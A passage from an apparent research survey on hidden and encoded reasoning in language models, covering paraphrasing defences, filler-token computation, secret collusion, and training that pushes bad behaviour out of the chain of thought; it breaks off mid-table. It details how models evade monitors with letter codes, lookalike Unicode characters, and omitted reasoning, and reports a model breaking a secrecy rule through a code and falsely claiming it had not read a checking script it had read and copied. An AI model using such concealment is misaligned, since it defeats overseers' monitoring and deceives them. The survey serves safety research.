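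The election puzzle needs far less, because its answer requires only one bit from the opening, namely which party won. Low capacity therefore protects much better against long hidden arguments than against a short hidden fact, and much of what a model might conceal from a monitor is short. In the working-days example, whether to use the stored answers is also a single bit.

Rewording also doesn't help with reasoning that the model never wrote down. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their method doesn't make a model's stated reasoning more faithful.

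### Where the defence gives way

The paraphraser has to be weaker than the writer, because one strong enough to read the code might also preserve the message, deliberately or not. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased text from GPT-4, which is one generation newer, and that worked. But the best model that a developer can trust not to use a code may fall further behind the best model in service, and paraphrasing would then reduce quality more and more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the same difficulty as a dilemma in which a dumb paraphraser may miss important things, while a smart one, such as a copy of the writer, may also be misaligned and collude with it.

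A weaker model also can't reword some choices, even if it understands the text perfectly. To remove a message encoded in the choice of an example, the paraphraser would have to find a different example that works equally well. A large prime number in a piece of cryptography is even harder to replace. Even a paraphraser that flags the digits as a possible message may be unable to produce another suitable prime.

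In other cases the paraphraser can't determine which changes are safe. For example, a writer can hide one bit of information in the order of two interchangeable function calls. Because the order of calls sometimes matters, the paraphraser can't safely swap them without a good understanding of the rest of the code, so the bit stays. This is a problem because much of the known reward hacking happens in programming.

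Roger and Greenblatt suggest giving lower scores to text that is needlessly hard to reword. A judge could require the standard textbook example, primes from a common library, or coding rules that leave little choice. They demonstrated a similar approach with the suspiciousness score, which was only partly effective against the acronyms.

Paraphrasing can also come too late. To protect a CoT, a developer would split it into pieces and reword each piece before the model continues. If the pieces are long, the model has room to use its code before the next rewording. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that a model could then reason at length in code and state only the result in words whose meaning survives a paraphrase. In the working-days example, the model might spend a page working out in code that it should copy the test answers, then remark that a table would be the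 cleanest design. The remark would keep its meaning after paraphrasing, even though the coded reasoning would be lost.

Nobody knows how to paraphrase a few tokens at a time, so Roger and Greenblatt listed hidden reasoning within a single short CoT among the threats they were not tackling directly. They had in mind longer texts with clear boundaries, such as the notes a model keeps between sessions or the messages that copies of it send each other. Interrupting a model may itself hurt its performance. In an exploratory experiment for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking a model to break its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 7%.

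The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte depends on the codes used to estimate it. It is probably too high in some respects. The hand-built codes used hash functions and long private notes that a model couldn't run in its layers, and the writer and decoder agreed on the code beforehand, which two copies of a model in different circumstances may not be able to do. People can also spend hundreds of hours perfecting a code. But the limit may be too low in other respects, because a model with a long history of reinforcement learning might exploit irregularities of language that no human would think of, and nobody trained a code against the paraphraser. When a reader asked about stronger encryption, the reply under Roger and Greenblatt's announcement was that better codes might indeed get much more than 3 bits per kilobyte past the paraphraser. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic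 Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, dispute that developers can rely on paraphrasing to remove encoded reasoning.

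## Hidden computation and covert messages, 2024

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a small transformer can be trained to solve hard problems while writing only dots. Paraphrasing can't disrupt this kind of reasoning because it never appears in the text. Other researchers that year studied models that pass secrets to each other, which do have to be in the text.

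### How a row of dots can help

The discussion of Sachan's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) includes the natural objection that a fixed string with no meaning in any task can't give a model any information about the task at hand. Early results were consistent with this. Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit from adding dots, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

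But each dot also lets the model do more computation. A transformer computes new activations at every token, layer by layer, and each layer can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions. The activations at a dot can therefore hold a partial result, which the model can use when it reaches the answer. A hundred dots add a hundred positions where the model can compute such results, all with access to the question.

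To test this, Pfau and colleagues used a puzzle called 3SUM. The model reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

A list of 12 entries contains 220 possible trios but only 66 pairs. Attention, the mechanism by which one position reads from others, compares positions two at a time, so a shallow network can't check every trio in a long list at once. Dots let it divide the work. At each dot, the model adds up one pair, then in the next layer searches the list for a third entry that would complete the trio. At the end, it checks whether the search succeeded at any dot.

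The four-layer network had 34 million parameters and learned from 10 million examples. With lists of six entries, it solved the puzzle with or without dots. With lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through the data. Pfau and colleagues describe the 66% result as near-random.

They also checked that the network used the dots to compute its answers. They froze a trained network, except for its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This roughly matches the pairing method's prediction, since the network had about twice as many dots as pairs. On an easier version of the task, which the network could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough.

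In a second puzzle, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but a random offset disguised all the digits. Only the last token of the question revealed the offset, so the model couldn't start work while reading. The filler was a repetition of the question. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with filler, against 78.7% without it and 95.1% with a written chain of thought. A monitor would have little reason to flag a model for restating the question, though it would notice a page of dots.

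### The training it took

The network learned this use of dots with help from worked examples. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had a written CoT that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Each sum was independent of the others, so the network could apply the method shown in the written examples at many dots simultaneously.

When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than with no filler. They also tried training on a more natural CoT, in which the model checks whether the first digits of a trio add up to zero and goes on to the next digits only if they do. In eight of nine runs, this training didn't help the network use dots, and in the ninth it barely used them. Most reasoning that people write down is like this CoT, with each step depending on the last. The success with dots, like the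 election code that Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5-Turbo, showed what a model could do after carefully chosen training.

Unlike the election code, the row of dots is the same for every problem, so it contains no information that a key could extract. Only the activations vary, which makes this internalised reasoning, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* classifies it. The paper concludes that a developer who wants to show that a model is harmless without its CoT has to let it use filler during the test, or the test may underestimate what the model can do.

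### What dots cannot replace

When a model writes out an intermediate result, that result enters the network again at the bottom layer and can be processed further. A result that reaches the top layer at a dot goes no further, because the next token will be a dot regardless. A network with 100 layers therefore gets only 100 layers of sequential processing, however many dots it has.

A transformer that produces dots stays within a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if one type of transformer writes polynomially many steps instead, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

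For example, a model can compute parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, by writing a running tally about as long as the string. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that if the model could write only dots, the number it needed would grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length, at least in a simplified transformer whose attention heads each attend to a single position.

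The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares adding dots to making a network's layers larger, and writing out a CoT to adding more layers. On that basis, it treats the result of Pfau and colleagues as evidence against long secret reasoning. A reply points out that the two can trade off. If a step that would normally take many layers can be spread over many dots and finished in three layers, more layers remain for later steps.

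Either way, the limit on depth does little about a decision as simple as copying the expected answers out of a test file.

### Filler in later models

Pfau and colleagues expected language models to start using filler if ordinary text contained enough suitable problems and demonstrations. By 2025, some models were doing so with no training aimed at it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report a finding by Ryan Greenblatt that counting to 300 before answering nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts. They found gains of their own in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and had mixed results:

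| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Accuracy with filler (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Questions linking three facts | 18 | 34 | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8 | 57.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
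| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multi-step arithmetic | 34.5 | 32.7 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 30.9 | Baherwani and colleagues |

Baherwani and colleagues measured their largest gain, 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. This result is one of their least certain because outsiders can't insert filler into that model's answers, and the researchers warn that selection effects may have influenced the figure.

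Brauer and colleagues then read what the models had computed at the dots. They used a *logit lens*, which converts the activations in a middle layer into the words they most resemble, and gave the 50 strongest words to a second model to interpret. On problems the models had solved, this recovered the hidden intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. Transplanting the activations at the dots from one system of equations into another showed that the models relied on what they had stored there. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the other problem.

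The intermediate values in those equations also appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but across more positions. This fits the theory that dots add width but not depth. The method needs access to the activations and a hidden thought that a word or number can name, so an intention to deceive may be harder to find than a fact such as Mozart's age at death.

Not all of the benefit of filler comes from working on the question. In one test on the open model Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from accessing the question, and filler still helped with multiplication. Nobody has a full explanation for this.

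They also tested whether a model could use filler for a second, hidden task. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers and reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products it caught from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its multiplication worse. The hidden task required very little calculation, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, and the gains were not significant in two harder conditions.

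Training did little to strengthen models' ability to use filler. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for some kinds of filler, such as lists of colours, but filler gave it no advantage that lasted after training. Fine-tuning on examples also failed. These direct attempts didn't reproduce whatever gave newer models the ability.

### Secret messages between models

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) considered several AI agents that work together while a monitor reads their messages. They defined secret collusion as agents coordinating against the rules and using steganography to hide it.

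They explain why training could favour this with a simple sum. Suppose an agent's objective J consists of its main goal g, such as the return on an investment portfolio, and a term h that falls when the monitor catches it breaking a rule:

J = g + h

If collusion raises g and secrecy leaves h unchanged, secret collusion scores higher than honest work. The reward has the same form as the one Skaf and colleagues later wrote for a penalised chain of thought. Motwani and colleagues stress that secret collusion requires no intention to deceive. They add that honest work scores higher than open collusion, but this is true only if the penalty is larger than the gain.

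The experiments tested whether models had the skills that steganography requires. Two agents that can't agree on a code in advance must each choose the same one independently. GPT-4 and a copy of itself settled on the same simple scheme about 56% of the time and on the same complex one about 16% of the time. Given a familiar scheme, GPT-4 encoded and decoded text correctly 92% of the time with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and 54% of the time with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The output of both schemes is plainly not English and would not fool a monitor, so these encoding tests don't measure whether a model can hide a message.

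One test required a sender and a receiver to coordinate through innocent-looking text while an overseer model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time. Its skills were generally much stronger than those of older and smaller models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5.

In a case study, Motwani and colleagues tested whether a model would use such skills against its instructions. They gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, repeatedly told it not to share the information, and told it that an overseer was reading its output. When a user asked for investment advice, GPT-4 refused. But it passed on the information if the user supplied some shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked.

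This is more troubling than a test of skill, because the model broke an explicit rule once it could do so unseen. But the user supplied the means of concealment and asked for the secret, which is very different from a model inventing a code itself. Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable of advanced steganography, and that monitoring combined with ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk.

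They were less confident about paraphrasing. They proved that even a perfect paraphraser leaves a channel whose capacity can be as large as the *semantic entropy* of the messages, which measures how much freedom the sender has over what to say rather than how to say it. Agents that coordinate on a task often have much of this freedom.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) examined whether covert signalling can arise without anyone teaching it, a question these tests of skill left open. According to Baherwani and colleagues, it showed that steganographic collusion can emerge unintentionally when a reward is badly specified, and that standard countermeasures such as paraphrasing are not enough to prevent it. Of the 2023 and 2024 language-model experiments discussed so far, it comes closest to meeting the criterion that a precursor's model must find the concealment itself.

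### Writing to another model and writing to oneself

Skaf and colleagues distinguish such communication from steganographic reasoning, in which a model passes information to its future self. Both require the writer and reader to share a code, so evidence that training can produce one is somewhat relevant to the other.

In one respect, it should be easier for a model to write coded messages to itself than to another agent. Two agents have to arrive at the same code, and GPT-4 often failed to do so even with a copy of itself. A model that reads its own CoT has the same weights and context as it had when writing. Skaf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can then teach it to write the code and respond to it at the same time.

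But a model also has less need to write to itself in code. Another agent can learn a secret only from the message, so if the monitor penalises plain words, the agents must use a code or fail to share it. A model partway through its own CoT can still use the question and the activations at every earlier token. It can do a short calculation without writing it out, as the work on filler tokens shows. Covert signals between models are therefore weak evidence that a model under the same pressure would encode its own reasoning.

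In one of Baherwani and colleagues' training experiments, Qwen3-235B had to answer two questions in a row, and its reward fell as reasoning about the second question took up a larger share of the text. A monitor checked the reasoning about the first question for anything relevant to the second. The model padded its reasoning about the first question, which reduced the share just as well as hiding notes for the second question there would have. The questions were school-level word problems, so padding was easy.

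The result was different in a separate experiment, where the model earned more if it answered correctly and a second model, given the same reasoning, did not. The first model learned to leave cues about which part of its text to trust, while the second model followed the misleading rest. Baherwani and colleagues consider this a weak form of hidden computation. In one of its two strategies, the first model wrote the correct answer in its reasoning in plain English.

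## Penalising words in the chain of thought, 2025

In 2025, Skaf and colleagues rewarded models for their answers while penalising words in their reasoning, which none of the 2023 and 2024 experiments described so far had done. The models replaced the penalised words with others and kept solving the tasks in the same way. By then, OpenAI had already reported its result from frontier training.

### From o1 to the small experiments

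Reasoning models reached the public with o1, which OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write a long CoT before answering. It solved 74% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI already saw the CoT as something to monitor, so it ruled out training the CoT to comply with company policy.

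In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI released R1 and described its training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewarding the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language made it slightly worse at its tasks, but that the company used the reward anyway because people found the text easier to read.

OpenAI's result followed in March 2025. As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* summarises it, training a model against a CoT monitor can produce chains of thought containing bad behaviour that the monitor cannot detect. (That paper goes on to argue that penalties on the output alone can do the same.)

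This left open whether the model had internalised its reasoning, encoded it or never needed it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel note in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) that OpenAI did not show that the model used the suppressed reasoning to compute anything. McCarthy, Georgiev and colleagues also doubt in *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025) whether the cheats OpenAI saw were complex enough to require a CoT.

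McCarthy and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which a small model needs to write its steps down. They posted their results on 11 April 2025, about a month after OpenAI's report. Skaf and colleagues included those results in their larger paper, which appeared on 2 June, and NeurIPS accepted it later that year. The paper tests the mechanism that the earlier authors had only argued about.

### What the reward pays for

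The clearest task is a coin puzzle. The model receives a list of instructions, each of which either flips the coin or leaves it as it is, and must output which side is up at the end. A model reasoning normally writes "heads" or "tails" after each instruction and gives the last one as its answer.

The monitor was a program that searched the CoT for strings on a list. If it found n of them, the model's reward was

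r = r_task − (1 − e^(−kn)), with k = 0.075

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model works through ten instructions and writes a penalised word for each. The penalty is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 0.53, so a correct answer earns 0.47. The alternatives compare as follows, on the assumption that the model is always right when it reasons:

| What the model does | Penalised words | Average task reward | Penalty | Average total |
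|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons plainly | 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guesses without reasoning | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Replaces half of the penalised words | 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Replaces all of them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows a problem for studying codes. Once plain reasoning contains eight or more penalised words, a model does better by writing nothing and guessing. A model would tend to learn this early in training, because it can shorten its text without inventing anything. McCarthy and colleagues found that if the penalty came too early, the CoT could shrink towards nothing and the model would stop solving the puzzle. Skaf and colleagues therefore added a length penalty to remove the advantage of skipping the reasoning.

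The exponential penalty is useful partly because it never quite reaches 1, so it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. It also makes the last few removals the most valuable. Going from ten penalised words to nine raises the reward by about 0.04, and going from one to none raises it by 0.07. But at fifty words, removing one adds just 0.002, so a model that uses many penalised words has almost no incentive to start cutting them.

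McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by phasing the penalty in. For the first ten training steps, they rewarded only correct answers, so that the model learned the puzzle. They then penalised "Heads" and "Tails", which taught it to write more concisely. After 20 steps, they added "H" and "T", in upper or lower case, at nine-tenths of the weight. They say they delayed this penalty because the model's early, wordy reasoning was full of these letters, which suggests that the program counted them wherever they occurred.

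They also had to keep the model from settling into a single way of writing. A model that words its answer to the coin puzzle the same way every time will never use a new word, and their first runs failed for this reason. Raising the training bonus for varied wording from 0.001 to 0.02 appeared to help prevent this, though they did not check which of their adjustments were necessary.

The researchers never told the model to use a code, so the penalty was its only incentive to develop one. But they had closed off the easier ways of avoiding the penalty, so the runs show what a model may do when it must keep writing without using certain words. In ordinary training, it could often leave the thought out instead.

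### Synonyms for "multiply"

In the multiplication task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, had to break a product into easier parts. To multiply 23 by 47, for instance, it might write 20\*47 + 3\*47 and add the results. McCarthy and colleagues penalised the multiplication sign and then lengthened the list each time the model found a way round it:

| Penalised strings | What the model wrote instead |
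|---|---|
| The asterisk | "times" |
| The asterisk, "x", "mult", "times", "and", "by", "prod" | "\cdot", the typesetting command for a raised dot |
| About 70 synonyms and symbols suggested by ChatGPT | A different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk |

The calculation stayed the same throughout. Skaf and colleagues consider this crucial because it means the penalty changed the vocabulary of the reasoning but not the method.

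Anyone could read these chains of thought without a key. The third substitution is almost the opposite of steganography as usually understood, because a human reader sees an ordinary multiplication but the character used isn't on the program's list. In a quick test on logic puzzles about invented creatures, the model avoided a penalty on the word "tumpus" by misspelling it as "tumpsus".

During reinforcement learning, the model learned to use substitutes that were missing from the list of 70 forbidden strings, even though another model had helped draw up the list. A developer who tracked only the number of flagged words would have seen it fall and might have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped multiplying.

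### Letters for the sides of a coin

The coin puzzle produced stranger results, because "heads" has no everyday synonym like "times" for "\*". In several runs, the model wrote "S" for heads and "D" for tails. It used "P" and "D" in another run, and "R" and "L" in a third. One run ended with characters that looked like "H" and "T" but had different Unicode values, as had also happened with the asterisk.

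In one run that McCarthy and colleagues examined in detail, the CoT used three letters. A typical CoT was S, L, R, L, S, R, followed by the answer "Heads". "R" appears to mean heads, "L" tails, and "S" the same side as before. Read this way, the sequence fits a coin that started on heads, stayed there, went to tails, heads and tails, stayed on tails, and ended on heads.

Such a reading could still be wrong about how the model got its answer. It might have tracked the coin in its activations and written the letters as decoration. To find out, the researchers started the CoT themselves and let the model continue, over 320 samples for each version:

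| Text inserted at the start | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 |
| "Flip 1:" | 98 |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56 |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55 |
| "Flip 1: S" | 50 |

The second row is a control. Inserting text does no harm by itself, so the damage must come from the letter.

If the first instruction flips the coin half the time, an inserted "R" is correct by chance in half the puzzles. A model that ignored the letter would stay at 98% accuracy, while one that relied on it completely would get about half of its answers right. Each later flip only reverses the previous side, so a wrong starting side leads to a wrong answer. The measured 50% to 56% is close to what complete reliance would produce. McCarthy and colleagues also read some of the continuations, and the model seemed to reason from the inserted letter as if it were correct.

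This is good evidence that the model's answers depended on the letters. It is more direct than the evidence for Roger and Greenblatt's election code, because the researchers changed a single letter in a trained model's reasoning and its answers changed too. This time, nobody had written the code for the model or trained it on worked examples.

It is less clear how secret the code was. A commenter on the April post suggested that "S" and "D" might stand for "same" and "different". If the coin starts on heads, "same" means heads and "different" means tails, so the letters would be another plain description of the coin rather than a cipher. The commenter thought that the same small model, used as the monitor, could probably have understood them. "R" and "L" are harder to explain this way, but anyone who saw a few puzzles with their answers could quickly work out what they meant.

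### How rarely the model found a code

McCarthy and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with their final settings and three random seeds. Only one run learned to solve the puzzle while avoiding the penalty. Many earlier runs had also failed.

They were surprised by how small a change the model needed to make to earn more reward. In some runs, it had already reduced its CoT to a bare list, such as "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", and only had to replace one "H" with another letter. With six flips, the reward formula makes that change worth about 0.05, provided the answer remains correct. Yet the reward could stay flat for long stretches.

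The obstacle was exploration, as Roger and Greenblatt had foreseen in 2023. Three further observations support this. When a run succeeded, its reward often rose sharply after a plateau, as if the model learned the code quickly once it had found it. Runs converged faster the more ready-made coded solutions the researchers added to the training batches. And a model prompted to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails learned to do so quickly and reliably.

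Roger and Greenblatt's attempts had not produced even a one-bit code. The coin code carries one bit per flip, so reinforcement learning can find such a code, but it needed a lot of help and failed in two of the final three runs.

Larger models might find codes more easily. McCarthy and colleagues saw no notable difference when they briefly tried a model with seven billion parameters instead of three billion, but that is a narrow range. Schulz and colleagues later compared much larger models on a packing problem whose many arbitrary choices make it easy to hide information. The prompt described a code, and the models were rewarded only for their final answer to a hidden puzzle. A model with 35 billion parameters never did better than guessing, while one with 397 billion started using the code on its own and reached 100% accuracy within 30 training steps. Frontier training also uses far more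 attempts than these experiments did, which matters when success depends on a lucky attempt.

### From particular names to names in general

Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model penalised for writing certain strings learns only to avoid those strings. They used a seven-billion-parameter model and a set of short stories. The model had to keep track of the characters to answer questions about them, and it lost reward for writing certain characters' names in its reasoning.

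The model learned to replace those names with stand-ins. When the researchers gave it stories about characters whose names had not appeared in training, it replaced those names too. According to Skaf and colleagues, it had developed a general scheme for the class of names rather than a separate substitute for each one.

A developer can penalise only some of the phrases that reveal a behaviour. Suppose the developer penalises "test file" and "expected answers" in the reasoning of a model that special-cases its tests. If the effect generalises as it did with names, the model may also stop writing phrases the developer never thought of, such as "checking script" and "sample outputs". The monitor would then be unable to use those phrases to detect the special-casing.

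Names are an unusually easy class to generalise over, though. In most stories, a name only distinguishes one person from another, so a model could use any other distinct labels, such as "the first person" and "the second person", and lose nothing. A thought such as "these tests only check ten dates" has content that the model may need later, and an arbitrary label can't convey that content unless the label already has that meaning for the model. The story experiment shows that substitution spreads within a well-defined class on one kind of task. Other experiments examined whether it spreads from one task to another.

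### A hidden word or a hidden argument

All three tasks depend on a monitor that can only match strings. The coin code is steganographic as Skaf and colleagues use the word, because it got past that monitor and the model relied on it to reach its answers. But writing "times" instead of the "\*" that the monitor checks for also counts as steganographic, which is a very broad use of the word.

Schulz and colleagues reserve "steganographic reasoning" for text that reasons about one subject while appearing to be about another. They say that Skaf and colleagues' models learned to avoid flagged words but that their reasoning stayed legible. Elsewhere in the paper, they classify the experiment as encoded reasoning, which they describe as illegible but unconcealed. The inconsistency is understandable, because anyone who writes mathematics can read "\cdot", while a bare column of S and D is illegible.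 None of the examples looks innocuous, though. A reader who found a column of unexplained letters above the answer to a coin puzzle would guess that the letters kept track of the coin.

Hiding the same puzzle inside other text is much harder. Schulz and colleagues trained their 35-billion-parameter model to track a two-state value over five steps, which is the coin puzzle in another form. The model learned almost immediately when it could write an obvious code. When it had to hide the record in the formatting of an algebra answer, it got only 69% of the values right after 760 training steps, even though the prompt supplied the code. Guessing would give 50%. The model recorded the first value correctly but was close to guessing from the third onwards.

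Using a language model to read and judge the reasoning also changes the result. Roger tested this in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (October 2025). The model solved mathematics problems and earned extra reward when the monitor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that the model's reasoning did not look like mathematics or English. The prompt told the model that its reasoning could be weird.

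The model got past the first version of the monitor by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in plain English below it. Roger then had the monitor pick out the lines that looked most like mathematics and judge only those. With this change, the model never produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion generated tokens. It either wrote nonsense that barely helped or kept writing readable solutions. Roger advises caution about these failures because the model and the training run were small, and one commenter guessed that the model was between ten and a thousand times too small to succeed.

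The two results are compatible because the models had to disguise different amounts of text. In the coin puzzle, two words carry all the information the monitor is looking for, so the model can leave the rest of its reasoning unchanged. A solution to a mathematics problem contains quantities, operations and reasons in nearly every line, so a model would need something closer to a new language to disguise it. Roger had predicted in 2023 that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to produce such a language.

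A model may learn to exploit a stronger monitor too. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural networks to score R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Roger's first monitor failed in this way. McCarthy and colleagues suggested training against language-model monitors next, because developers ultimately care whether a model can get past its monitor, by a code or any other means.

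The tasks of Skaf and colleagues also contain no wrongdoing. The researchers wanted the model to track a coin, so they penalised an honest description of the intended work, whereas OpenAI penalised descriptions of cheating. Both setups reward an outcome and penalise certain words, but the difference could affect how the model responds. A model penalised for describing a cheat can either hide the description or stop cheating. In the coin puzzle, avoiding the penalty by not tracking the coin would mean giving up the correct answer.

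Choosing tasks that need a CoT also makes the experiments less representative of frontier models. The coin puzzle works as a test because a three-billion-parameter model can barely do better than guessing without written reasoning. By 2026, Schulz and colleagues found that frontier models could nearly solve a ten-step version without writing any reasoning. If such a model were trained with the same penalty on words but no penalty for brevity, it could stop writing its reasoning. A smaller model could do the same on a task where it can cheat without written reasoning.

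### Whether someone could have run the test sooner

The experiments were cheap. Skaf and colleagues report three runs of six hours each on hardware that rented for $7.98 an hour, or about $144 in total. This excludes failed runs and the search for settings that worked, but a university group could afford even many times that amount.

The software was also available before OpenAI's report. McCarthy and colleagues used a code library from *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a minimal reproduction of R1-Zero's training that was online by 24 January 2025. TinyZero could train the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model on two graphics processors. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported the Berkeley team's claim that reproducing the training on a number puzzle had cost less than $30.

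From late January 2025, anyone with this library, a list of forbidden words and a few hundred dollars could have trained a model on the coin puzzle. McCarthy and colleagues must have done their runs between then and 11 April. Some runs may have started before OpenAI published in March, although their post cites OpenAI's result as part of its motivation.

An earlier date is plausible too. The training algorithm, PPO, dates from 2017, and developers had long used it to train chat models on human ratings. The coin puzzle needs only a model that can follow instructions and reason in a few short lines. During 2024, a group with some experience of reinforcement learning could probably have run the experiments Roger and Greenblatt had asked for, though it would have had to write more of the software itself.

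The low success rate may help to explain why nobody had done this before. Only one run in three succeeded after careful tuning, so someone who made two or three untuned attempts would most likely have seen the model shorten its reasoning and lose accuracy without recovering. They would naturally have concluded that small models can't do this.

A successful run in February 2025 would have shown OpenAI, with little effort, that penalising a word can remove the word without removing the method. It would have been poor evidence of what would replace the word, because the coin-flipping model needed its notes and was not allowed to stop writing.

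## Obfuscation without a penalty on the reasoning, and its spread to new tasks

After its March 2025 result, OpenAI proposed that developers leave the CoT alone and penalise bad behaviour only in the output, using monitors that never see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, published at ICLR 2026, reports that this doesn't reliably protect the CoT. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) summarise the paper in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*. They describe small open models whose reasoning stopped mentioning things the researchers had penalised only in the output, which is an example of feedback spillover.

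### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Take a model that reads a question q, writes a CoT c and then writes an output o. The probability of the whole text is a product:

π(c, o | q) = π(c | q) × π(o | q, c)

REINFORCE, the simple training method in the project's first experiments, finds the change to the weights that would make this text more likely and multiplies it by the reward. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the change has two parts. Call them g_CoT, which makes the CoT more likely, and g_out, which makes the output more likely after that CoT. The reward also has two parts: r_task for a correct answer, and r_out, which is negative when the output contains something forbidden. Multiplying out gives the update

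(r_task + r_out)(g_CoT + g_out) = r_task g_CoT + r_task g_out + r_out g_CoT + r_out g_out

The term r_out g_CoT applies the output's penalty to the reasoning, because later words depend on earlier ones. Suppose the working-days model always special-cases its tests and gets a reward of 1 for it. Its closing summary mentions the test file in 80% of cases when its CoT does, and in 10% when its CoT doesn't. If a summary that mentions the file is penalised by 0.5, the average reward is 0.6 when the CoT mentions the file and 0.95 when it doesn't, so training favours CoTs that leave it out. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover.

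The last term, r_out g_out, changes the weights that produce both the output and the CoT. An update that makes "I read the test file" less likely in a summary can therefore make it less likely everywhere, including in the CoT. This is called parametric feedback spillover. One reader of *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an earlier note on the same project, expected spillover to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their response. The objection was fair, because the experiments at that point had used only Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters.

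### What disappeared from the reasoning

In the earlier note's most informative experiment, the model couldn't succeed honestly. Its task was to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit the number to a checking script. The researchers had shifted the stored answer by a random amount, so the script always rejected the true size. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer from the script or alter the script.

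They first penalised the output for containing the phrase "ground truth", which was also the name of the variable that held the answer. The phrase almost vanished from the CoT, and the model did no worse at the task. But it typically wrote "answer" instead, so anyone reading the CoT could still follow what it was doing.

They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the output talked about reading the script. Early in training, the model openly noted in its CoT that the script gave the answer as 7. Later, it started work on the grid again and never mentioned the script, but still submitted the stored answer. In most of its outputs, it claimed that it couldn't read the script, even though it had read it in the same turn. These runs passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without a penalty. One run that was four times as long ended at 87%, with a judge score of 0.05 for the CoT, so concealment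 may lower the pass rate less with more training.

The model was omitting a thought it didn't need to write, since copying a number out of a file takes a command but no calculation. In its place, the model wrote out work on the grid, which was vacuous because an honest count could never earn the reward. A commenter pointed out that none of this was steganographic reasoning, and the researchers agreed.

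Drori and colleagues then tested three environments, averaging the results of ten runs for each kind of training. They call the remedies in the last column "mind & face" and "reward targeting".

| Environment | Model | Penalised in the output | Effect on the CoT | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
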